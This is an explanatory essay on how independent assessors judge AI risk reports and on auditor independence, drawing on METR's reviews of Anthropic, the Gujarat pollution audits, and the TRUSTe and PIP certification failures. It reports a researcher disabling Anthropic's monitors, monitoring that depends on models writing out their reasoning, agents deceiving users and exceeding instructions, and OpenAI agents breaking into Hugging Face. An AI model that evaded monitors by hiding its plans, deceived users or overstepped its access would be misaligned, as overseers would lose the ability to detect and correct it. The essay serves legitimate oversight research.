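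Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an argument of this type. The company concluded from eight claims that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. These include claims that its models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, that the expected harm from known misalignment is low, and that severe unnoticed misalignment is very unlikely. Claim 7 is that the company's analysis of possible threats is sufficient. The invoice agent's safety case needed the same judgement about whether its list was complete.

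Anthropic gives four supporting reasons for its claim about unnoticed misalignment and rates each more cautiously than the claim, as "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Several moderate reasons can add up to a strong one, but only if they do not share a weakness. Suppose four checks would each miss a dangerous model one time in five. All four will miss it about once in 600 cases if their misses are unrelated, but one time in five if the same trick defeats them all. One limitation Anthropic lists is that its models may recognise tests more often than it believes, which could weaken more than one check at once.

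This structure lets critics say which step fails. METR (2026) did this in May, when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic argument that the risk of Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its staff. METR objected that the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". It also pointed out that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it completely, a possibility missing from the argument. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone, but accepted it because METR's own tests supported it and there had been no public report of such automation since the model's release. An auditor can therefore agree with a company's conclusion while finding that the company has failed to establish it.

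### METR's broad judgements

METR's later work shows how much the terms of such assessments vary. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, examined whether AI agents working inside four leading companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. On 20 October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the argument with eight claims. On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated how quickly Anthropic's models were improving, and METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined the company's own account of the danger.

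| | Access | Company's rights over the text | Conclusion | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | The most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with their raw reasoning, and non-public information | No veto; could redact non-public information, or withdraw silently before approving its use | Agents could start a small rogue deployment but not make it highly robust | "Plausibly" for the small deployment; METR expected the danger to grow within months |
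| Misalignment review, 20 October | Anthropic's internal Risk Report only | Could veto or redact; did neither | The risk from July's models was low | A best guess, with no confidence that the methods would have detected a higher risk |
| Acceleration assessment, 5 November | Eleven weeks with internal data and staff | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had | Models were improving about twice as fast as before | Very uncertain; 1.3 or 3 times would not have been a surprise |
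| Automated R&D review, 5 November | The private Risk Report and the data from those eleven weeks | Same as above | The risk from the models of 15 July was low, but they may have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold | Agreement on the risk; "plausible" for the threshold |

Companies could withdraw without this being disclosed, which limits what a reader can infer from the May report. It covers four companies, and outsiders cannot tell whether a fifth took part and left when the findings looked bad. METR also mentioned redactions only if it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, so the report omits some supporting details without notice. In exchange, METR examined models that the public could not use, and no company could stop publication.

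Anthropic could have stopped the October review but made no redactions, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company commented. The review's weakness was that the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, so they could test its reasoning but could not check most of its facts. The version they saw was fuller than the public one, and examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

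The November assessment had much broader access. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, a consultant's commentary (Brinsa, 2026), reports that METR received scores for unreleased models and interviewed researchers, but neither asked for nor got the chance to try those models. METR could therefore examine Anthropic's measurements but not repeat them, which matters for its conclusion.

### Verdicts that depend on what models cannot do

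Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train models to behave well, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

The May report had a similar basis, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises. The evidence included six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges. The agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts weeks, but they were much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent. They also routinely deceived users or exceeded their instructions when a task was hard. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. METR concluded that agents could not hide a large rogue deployment from an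 active investigation or keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

An argument from inability can be very strong. If a model cannot carry out an attack, nobody needs to know whether it would try. But the argument doesn't apply to a model that can. Suppose the evidence about a model's motives shows only that there is at most a 10% chance it will attempt serious sabotage this year. If an attempt would succeed one time in 10,000, the risk is at most 1 in 100,000. If the next model would succeed one time in ten, the same evidence about motives supports a limit of only 1 in 100. The actual risk may not have risen that much, because the new model may have no wish to sabotage anything, but the assessors could no longer rely on its inability to succeed.

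Some safeguards also depend on what models are unable to do. For the May report, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic and played the part of a misbehaving agent. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. But METR judged that this would be very hard for the models of the time, because they had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and the monitors could read it. If the monitors had been able to read the researcher's notes in the same way, they would have caught the attempt almost immediately. This protection would weaken if a future model could plan an attack without writing the plan down.

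The November assessment helps estimate how long such verdicts remain valid. If models would have needed a year to acquire a dangerous ability at the old pace, they would need about six months at twice that pace. This is only a rough estimate, because METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and stealth may improve at a different rate. The October review covered the risk as of July, but according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training another unreleased model in August or September and one more in September or October.

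METR limited its May verdict on automated research to Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". Brundage and colleagues call this kind of limit a validity condition, a stated assumption on which a finding depends. They want findings to lapse automatically when such an assumption fails. For example, a finding about the invoice agent should lapse when somebody gives the agent a new tool. A condition about ability is harder to apply because somebody has to measure whether the new model is more capable, and Anthropic reported in August that its models had already reached the top of its best tests for this.

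A good record in use is limited evidence of safety. In an earlier review of whether Opus 4.6 might sabotage work, METR (2026) rated the risk as very low but not negligible, partly because the model had been in use for weeks without a serious incident. Like a clean test record, those weeks are evidence against frequent, visible harm, but they are weak evidence about a rare catastrophe or sabotage that nobody would notice for months. This evidence applies to a successor only as far as it resembles Opus 4.6.

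### When the evidence is missing

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its November assessment. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about.

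METR had access to the redacted evidence, so the redactions do not weaken its conclusion. They do make the conclusion harder for anyone else to assess, and METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement more than would be ideal.

Readers can still check parts of the argument, because METR published its analysis of benchmark scores, which uses an index that combines many tests. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times their earlier rate, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. As Brinsa notes, that interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks produce estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of them fit the data about equally well, so the published scores are compatible with either a slight acceleration or a near tripling of the rate. Most of the METR team settled on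 "about twice" based partly on evidence that the public cannot see.

The cause of the acceleration is even harder to check. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration in October to the use of AI, but called this a subjective estimate with substantial uncertainty, and Anthropic's own staff did not agree on the answer. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR had seen no major obstacle to further progress over the next twelve months, but was not confident in this finding and had changed its mind about possible obstacles several times during the assessment.

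A reader can also check whether a number measures what they want to know. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these polls as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and because speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same factor. Someone who quoted the staff's estimate as METR's finding would overstate the acceleration sixfold.

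Comparison with other companies helps less. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that OpenAI published richer data about itself later in November and found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure. This makes the doubling at Anthropic look less like a general trend, but OpenAI's data cannot refute the doubling because the two companies train different models. Outsiders will be able to check the estimate more directly if Anthropic releases the models behind it and others can test them.

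An assessor who has seen the hidden evidence can tell readers whether the published part gives a fair picture. In a pilot review of an Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) read the unredacted text and judged that the redactions were justified on balance and accurately marked. In November 2026, the same kind of comparison led METR to find that the public version of the August report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to Brinsa, Anthropic had told the public that AI was speeding up its research, though not yet by a factor of two. In the private version, its central estimate was just under two, and it considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. Readers could not have discovered this difference from the public version alone.

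If the invoice agent's vendor gives the finance director a redacted audit report, she can ask the auditor whether they saw everything the vendor removed, whether any conclusion depends on the removed material, and whether the vendor could have blocked publication. If the auditor answers that the finding on fraud rests entirely on two blacked-out pages, the director learns what the auditor believes about fraud but cannot judge for herself whether that belief is justified.

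## How much does the assessor's independence add?

Those questions help only if the auditor answers them honestly, and an auditor who hopes for the vendor's next contract has a reason not to. An independent auditor has less to lose by reporting a fault. She may also notice faults that the vendor's staff missed. If nobody on the development team considered that a fraudster might change the account number on a genuine invoice, even careful tests will not cover it. OpenAI says it invites outside testers partly to guard against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body of AI developers, lists independent methods and extra expertise among the possible benefits of outside testing.

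Independence cannot make up for a badly chosen question. If the vendor hires an honest firm to check who holds the passwords to its servers, the firm's report will be useless to someone worried about fraud. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but according to CDT's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, the law seems to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. Independence also cannot make up for too little access. SecureBio had no stake in the success of OpenAI's Astra model, but it had only four days to test it.

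### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best experiment on auditors' incentives studied pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly audit by a certified outsider. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, although no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and a firm that filed inaccurate reports could lose its certification. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors were evidently skipping some of the measurements.

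Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. They studied all 473 plants that were eligible for these audits in two industrial regions. Random assignment put 233 plants in the treatment group and left 240 under the old rules. For the treatment group, the researchers changed four things over two years:

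- They chose each plant's auditor at random, and the plant had to accept the choice.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings agreed with the engineers'.

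The researchers also sent the engineers to a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors. Auditors there had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the legal limit, and many of the false figures were just below it. In the treatment group, false reports of compliance were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80%. Some audit firms worked in both groups at once. The difference in reported pollution remained when the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two groups, which suggests that the same auditors became more honest under the new rules.

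About six months after the last audits, plants in the treatment group also polluted less than those in the other group, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties.

Because Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, the experiment cannot show how much each contributed. They thought the changes depended on one another. For example, a plant could undo the effect of a fixed fee by bribing the auditor if nobody repeated the auditor's readings.

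### Does the result carry over to AI?

Duflo and colleagues caution that their findings may not apply to other industries or countries. But AI audits usually share the arrangement that failed in Gujarat, in which the audited company chooses and pays the auditor. All the auditors working under that arrangement in Gujarat came from outside firms, so calling an assessor a third party is weak evidence that it reports honestly.

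Pollution is much easier to check than most claims about AI, however. Two teams with the same instruments can sample the same chimney ten days apart, and a false reading will stand out. A second firm could repeat parts of an invoice agent's audit in the same way, for example by rechecking a random fifth of the payments against the bank's records. But experts do not agree on how to measure whether a model would deceive its developer. If a fund paid assessors according to how closely their answers to that question matched a second assessor's, it would reward them for agreeing even when both were wrong.

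The Gujarat auditors also knew how to measure smoke. An honest AI assessor may still not know how to find the fault, and no payment scheme will fix that. Finally, Gujarat's regulator could act on an accurate report by fining a plant or cutting off its electricity, while most AI assessments have no such authority behind them.

The experiment therefore gives good reason to change who chooses and pays AI assessors, but it provides no estimate of how many more faults they would report. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes a scheme much like the first half of the Gujarat treatment. Each leading company would pay a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A share of 0.05% would come to between $10 million and $50 million per company. The plan would also rotate assessors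 who work with a single company. Gujarat already had a rotation rule when its auditors were filing false reports, so the surprise re-checks may be more important to copy.

Assessors can have financial ties to AI companies besides fees. Koivula and Tlaie point out that assessors who used to work for an AI company may still own shares in it, and that others may hope for a job there. METR avoids the most obvious conflict by refusing AI companies' money. El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic* reported that it also refuses donations from employees of the companies it evaluates, and that in August it announced $71 million in donations over six months. But some of METR's staff used to work for companies it evaluates. David Sacks, a technology adviser to the Trump administration, has publicly questioned METR's links with people and investors connected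 to Anthropic. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* accuses evaluation organisations more generally of claiming an independence from AI companies that they do not have.

None of this shows that any particular METR finding is wrong, and METR has published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. But METR still depends on AI companies for access.

### Three grades of independence

An auditor can be independent in one respect but not in another. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three axes.

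| Grade | Who controls the auditor | What the auditor's AI shares with the agent | Who could alter the evidence without detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review their own work | The same model, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | Anyone, including the agent |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation | Tools, safeguards or hosting, but a different model version | The operator or the provider |
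| 2 | A separate organisation that the company hires and pays | At most a cloud service | The provider, by inventing a record before logging it |
| 3 | A third party appoints and pays the auditor, who has enforceable access rights | No trained component, and the data arrive by a separate route | Only someone who breaks the secure hardware that produced it |

The second axis matters because auditors now use AI agents themselves. Suppose the invoice agent's vendor hires an outside firm, which gets a grade of 2 for control. The firm checks the payments with an agent built on the same model, tools and safeguards as the invoice agent, so it gets 0 on the second axis. It works from the provider's ordinary logs, which get 1. The audit's overall grade is the lowest of the three, 0. A doctored invoice that got past the invoice agent would probably get past the firm's agent too. Having a person redo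 the important checks by hand would largely remove this problem, though the same invoices may still be difficult for both people and models.

Ghanem and Al-Bander use the lowest of an audit's three grades as its overall grade, because one weakness can be enough to produce a favorable opinion that the agent has not earned. An auditor controlled by the vendor can sign anything, and an honest auditor can reach the wrong conclusion from altered logs. But the rule assumes that a 2 on one axis is worth as much as a 2 on another, which nobody has established. In their calculations, some audits with an overall grade of 1 detect more than others with a 2. They therefore, sensibly, want auditors to publish all three grades.

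They also warn that a badly designed audit produces only "well-attested irrelevance", even if it gets a high grade. The grades measure independence, not whether the auditor asked the right question.

### Counting auditors who think alike

Adding more auditors helps less if they tend to make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two auditors have correlation ρ, then n auditors are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

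independent ones. This is the same correction that reduced 300 invoices from 12 templates to a smaller effective number. Nine auditors with a correlation of 0.5 count as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5) = 1.8. Ninety would count as 1.98, and no number of them would count as more than 2.

A correlation of that size is realistic. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine language models from seven families, acting as judges, gave about as much information as two independent judges would. This implies a correlation of about 0.44. The models were scoring text rather than auditing agents, so the figure may differ for audits.

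The formula describes how much averaging several opinions improves the result. It does not determine the chance that every auditor misses the same fault, which also depends on why their errors are correlated. If nine auditors each miss 10% of faults and their errors are independent, the chance that all nine miss a given fault is one in a billion. With a correlation of 0.44, the chance is 4.6% if there are some faults that every auditor of that type misses, but only 0.9% under another model, in which faults vary smoothly in how hard they are to find. Both models fit the same data on pairs of auditors, so telling them apart would require testing at least three auditors on the same faults.

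Ghanem and Al-Bander's most striking number also needs careful reading, because it comes from a model whose inputs they chose, not from measurements. They calculate that an internal audit team using a second agent from the same model family would find and report 5.9% of the faults the first agent had missed, counting only the types that leave a trace in ordinary logs. They assumed that 90% of the second agent's misses have the same cause as the first agent's, which means it catches 9.9% of the faults. They also assumed that an internal team reports 60% of what it catches, and 0.6 × 9.9% is 5.9%. Varying these two assumptions gives results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The calculation leaves out anything the human auditors would find for themselves.

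In the same model, an outside firm with tamper-evident records and an AI model from the agent's own family finds and reports 8.9% of faults of the type it handles worst. An internal team with even better-protected records and a different kind of AI model finds and reports 51.6%. This comparison alone does not establish that a company should buy a different AI model before it pays for an outside auditor.

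The Gujarat results are a reason to doubt this ranking. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume that an outside firm reports 90% of the faults it finds even when the company under audit pays its fee. In Gujarat, auditors paid this way hid violations in 29% of all readings, so they reported at most 71% of the violations. The comparison is rough because some of those auditors probably never took the measurement, but it suggests that Ghanem and Al-Bander may give too little weight to who controls the auditor.

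### What outside testers have found

Outside testing has caught faults in AI agents. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, tested ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two previously unknown security flaws. Under certain conditions, a skilled attacker could have taken control of the computer systems the agent was using and impersonated the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI's demonstration attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of hearing about them.

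At first, CAISI thought the two flaws were useless to an attacker. It recognised the danger only after specialists in conventional security and in AI agents had worked on the flaws together, so the discovery owed at least as much to expertise as to independence. CAISI also used ChatGPT Agent to help look for the flaws, so using the same model as the system under assessment need not ruin an assessment if people direct the work.

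In the same year, the UK AI Security Institute tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and its work shows how much access matters. OpenAI gave the institute unreleased prototypes, models without some of their usual restrictions, and the written reasoning of its internal safety monitors. The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI changed its products, enforcement and classifiers in response. OpenAI acknowledged that some of these failures would have been much harder to find without that access. In October 2026, METR published the results of another such test, in which one of its staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, a nonprofit, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents and found several new weaknesses.

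These cases may not be typical, since companies like to publicise tests that end in a quick repair. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) looked for companies' responses more systematically. Its researchers collected 1,120 findings from 449 evaluation reports on leading models, published between March 2023 and August 2026. Of these findings, 179 concerned a significant risk in an identifiable company's model. For 154 of them (86%), the researchers found no public document in which the company linked a specific and proportionate response to the finding.

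The share of problems that remain may be lower than 86%, because a company that fixed a fault quietly, or announced the fix without mentioning who found the fault, would count as not having responded. But outsiders cannot tell a quiet fix from no fix. The Belfer Center researchers also found that policymakers had taken up 40 of 211 adverse findings, and only one case involved binding action. In Gujarat, honest audits led to cleaner factories because the plants expected penalties. If nothing happens after an unfavourable finding, an assessor's independence may improve the report without making the agent safer.

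### Assessors inside the companies

In late 2026, AI companies began to give outside assessors much more access. After a series of incidents in which AI agents attacked real systems, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on 12 September to admit permanent outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised evaluators "employee-like access". On 29 September, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is voluntary, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The accord has four layers: controls within the company, an internal team that checks them, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It does not set up a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

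Anthropic's arrangement with METR began on 15 October. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that six METR employees had received desks, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's risk assessors, except to customer data, legally privileged material and the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions to their findings but cannot veto them. METR can object publicly to a redaction without revealing what it covers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* added that the six work separately even from METR colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic.

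OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November, with four assessors. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms.

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
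| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; cannot publish results about models that are only in internal use |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

These are a big advance on earlier practice. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* reproduces an earlier statement by METR that its work on GPT-4 and Claude should not be considered an audit, because it consisted of informal pilots.

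Critics say OpenAI's programme falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that the assessors had very narrow access and that none of them could read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Apollo may talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved, and must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with anyone else who gets in touch. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can also approve the members of many of the assessment teams. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but other critics share the magazine's doubts. According to thezvi, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired regard the programme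 as a retreat from the promise and say it still lets OpenAI hide what it wants to.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Apollo's terms also provide a partial remedy. OpenAI cannot remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable. If Apollo learns something from an employee and cannot establish it independently, it needs OpenAI's confirmation before publishing it, but it can tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm it. These terms protect readers against misleading omissions in the report. They do less for an employee who knows about a problem and does not want the company to find out who raised it. METR had proposed in October that developers allow private staff interviews, which would help such employees.

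Anthropic's publication terms are better, but they apply fully only to METR. CNA reported that Anthropic's partnerships with other evaluators were at an early stage and gave them more limited access. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. So two outside evaluators of the same company can differ greatly in how free they are to report bad news.

Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, who argued that a team of six cannot audit a frontier laboratory and would spend most of its time keeping up with the laboratory's documents. It also quotes John Strand of Black Hills Information Security, who called the arrangement the oversight people had been asking for. Both may be right, since six people can find serious faults without being able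 to show that there are no others.

An earlier investigation supports Krell's concern. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers then spent six days at OpenAI. Mother Jones reported that the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, even though they considered the agents much less reliable than human researchers. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's second axis, the independence of such an investigation depends partly on whose models the agents used.

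Anthropic compares its evaluators with the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, but admits that the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that a bank does not choose its examiners. METR's position at Anthropic falls between grades 2 and 3 for control, because Anthropic chose METR but METR takes no money from it.

Avani Desai (2026) argues in *Schellman CEO* that the White House Accord requires independent assessments without defining independence, saying who is qualified or explaining how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits and would profit from stricter rules about who may perform them. She is still right about what the accord omits, and the OpenAI programme illustrates the problem. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI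 safety agreement with four firms*, OpenAI says that the programme supports its commitments under the accord, yet one of the programme's four assessors works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The finance director can get some of these protections without waiting for better rules. Her company could choose and pay the invoice agent's auditor, perhaps together with the vendor's other customers, and make sure the vendor doesn't see the results first. It could ask the auditor to get payment records directly from the bank and have a person or a simple matching program check them, instead of the agent's own model. A second firm could repeat a random fifth of the checks. The vendor would still decide how much of its own systems the auditor could see, unless the customers made access a condition of buying.

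## Why does knowing that a report exists, and what it covers, say less than knowing how good it is?

If the vendor refuses all of those conditions, the finance director has only the registry entry and its June audit report. How much the report should change her mind depends on how often an unsafe agent would also have received one.

### How far a report should move belief

Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. In terms of odds, it is

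odds that the agent is safe, given the report = odds before × P(report | safe) / P(report | unsafe),

where P(report | safe) is the share of safe agents that have such a report. The fraction is the likelihood ratio. If safe and unsafe agents are equally likely to have the report, the ratio is 1 and the report should not change anyone's mind.

Consider two invented kinds of report, one easy to get and one from a demanding audit.

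| | Easy report | Demanding audit |
|---|---|---|
| Safe agents that have it | 90% | 80% |
| Unsafe agents that have it | 60% | 5% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1.5 | 16 |
| Belief that the agent is safe, starting from 50% | 60% | 94% |
| Belief that the agent is safe, starting from 10% | 14% | 64% |

A reader who knows only that a report exists does not know which column applies. Knowing its scope may not help, because both reports could cover the same version of the invoice agent, the same payments and the same three months. The reader can use scope to rule out an irrelevant report, such as an audit of server passwords when the concern is fraud, but not to judge whether a relevant report is strong.

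Most of the difference comes from how often unsafe agents pass. If every safe agent passed the demanding audit, instead of 80%, belief that a passing agent is safe would rise only from 94% to 95%. If 1% of unsafe agents passed, instead of 5%, it would rise from 94% to 99%. The director should therefore ask the auditor how likely an unsafe agent is to pass, which vendors seldom advertise.

### Who applies for a certificate

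The likelihood ratio also depends on who asks for a report. Suppose 10% of honest websites apply for a seal of approval and all of them get it, while 40% of dishonest websites apply and the certifier rejects half of those. Then 20% of dishonest sites have the seal but only 10% of honest ones do, even though the certifier rejected only dishonest sites. A visitor who thought a site was 50% likely to be honest should lower that to 33% when she sees the seal.

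Something like this happened with TRUSTe, which sold a privacy seal that websites displayed on their registration and payment pages. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, examined about half a million of the most visited websites. He measured their trustworthiness with data from SiteAdvisor, whose software entered a new email address in each sign-up form it found and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed programs that the sites offered and scanned for spyware.

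| | Trustworthy | Untrustworthy | Share untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 874 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without it | 515,309 | 13,148 | 2.5% |

In these counts, 0.17% of the trustworthy sites and 0.38% of the untrustworthy ones had the seal, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 0.45. Most sites with the seal were still trustworthy, but a visitor who knew these figures would have trusted a site slightly less after seeing the seal.

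Edelman blames lax checking. TRUSTe relied mainly on sites' descriptions of their own practices and collected fees from the companies it certified. It had reportedly revoked two certificates in ten years. It had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and decided that none required a member to change anything. One certified company, Direct Revenue, made advertising software known to install itself without the user's consent and reinstall itself after removal.

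Companies that adopted TRUSTe's seal late may have benefited from trust that better early members had built. None of the 28 sites that TRUSTe had certified by January 1998 were untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later measurements, compared with 3.4% of TRUSTe's 1,554 members in January 2006. Edelman had no record of how the early members behaved at the time, so he had to assume that they had not changed.

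TRUSTe rejected the study. In a blog post, TRUSTe (2006) called its process rigorous and wrote that 12% of applicants did not earn certification and that all the others had to make changes first. But as the invented seal shows, a rejection rate is not enough to establish that a process is rigorous. That depends on how many untrustworthy sites applied and how many of those TRUSTe caught.

A better objection is that Edelman sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which he disclosed in *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness*. Sites with the seal also tended to be more complex, which gave them more ways to fail SiteAdvisor's tests, although the result held when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads. And TRUSTe's privacy rules didn't limit how much email a member sent or what software it offered, so a site could follow the rules and still fail the tests. The study therefore shows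 that the seal was a poor guide to good business practice in general, which is what Edelman thinks visitors took it to mean, but it doesn't show that members broke TRUSTe's rules.

A stricter rival, BBBOnLine, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and reviewed them in more detail. Only three of the 287 BBBOnLine-certified sites in the sample (1%) were untrustworthy. This is weak evidence for Edelman's conclusion that stricter checks work, because a random group of 287 uncertified sites would contain three or fewer untrustworthy ones about 7% of the time. Among sites with forms or downloads, he estimated that BBBOnLine-certified sites were less trustworthy than uncertified ones, though that result was not statistically significant either.

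### What the certifier looked at

A certificate can also mislead readers who know its scope. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) sold breast implants with the CE mark, which a manufacturer needs to sell medical devices in the European Union. To use the mark, PIP needed approval from a certifier known as a notified body, and it chose the German company TÜV Rheinland. In 1997, TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system for the design, manufacture and final inspection of its implants, and it renewed the approval several times. In 2004, it certified the design of PIP's silicone implants after examining the design file.

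From late 2002, PIP filled many of its implants with a cheaper, unapproved silicone gel, even though this scope seemed to cover everything a patient would care about. French inspectors discovered the substitution in March 2010. Health authorities in France and elsewhere recommended removing the implants as a precaution, because they might rupture early and the gel was an irritant. A court later convicted PIP's managers of fraud.

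The certifier's methods explain how the fraud could go on for more than seven years. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017), TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit. It never examined the company's business records or had the implants inspected. PIP's staff hid the unapproved gel when they learned of an audit. An inspector who gives notice will see the approved gel whether the factory is honest or hiding unapproved gel, so the certificate had a likelihood ratio close to 1 as evidence that PIP used the approved gel.

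Courts then had to decide how much more the certifier should have done. Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient whose implants had been removed, claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland. The German judges asked the EU court what the law on medical devices required of a notified body. It answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or read business records, but did have a duty to be alert. Once there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements, they had to take every step necessary to find out whether the certificate could stand. The court added that a notified body's work is meant to protect patients, but left it to national law to decide when patients can claim damages.

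France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation (2023), found that such evidence had existed. PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004 but made about 20,000 implants that year, as many as in the previous three years combined. It removed its purchases of unapproved gel from its purchasing database but did not falsify the records for the approved gel. TÜV Rheinland's auditors had checked the purchasing department and could have seen the mismatch at their November 2004 audit. The court upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had failed in its duty of vigilance. But it cancelled the order to pay for all harm since April 2001, because the lower court had contradicted itself by holding the auditors responsible for implants made before there was anything to notice. It sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon.

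In a companion ruling on the same day, the Cour de cassation (2023) considered the French subsidiary that carried out many of the audits. The subsidiary's auditors had noticed significant, recurring departures from the approved system in sterilisation and complaint handling, but they played these down in their reports, recommended keeping the certificate, and grew steadily closer to the manufacturer. According to Bandon-Tourret and Clarac (2025), in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*, the court ruled again in 2024 that the certifier could be liable because it should have made unannounced or better-targeted inspections.

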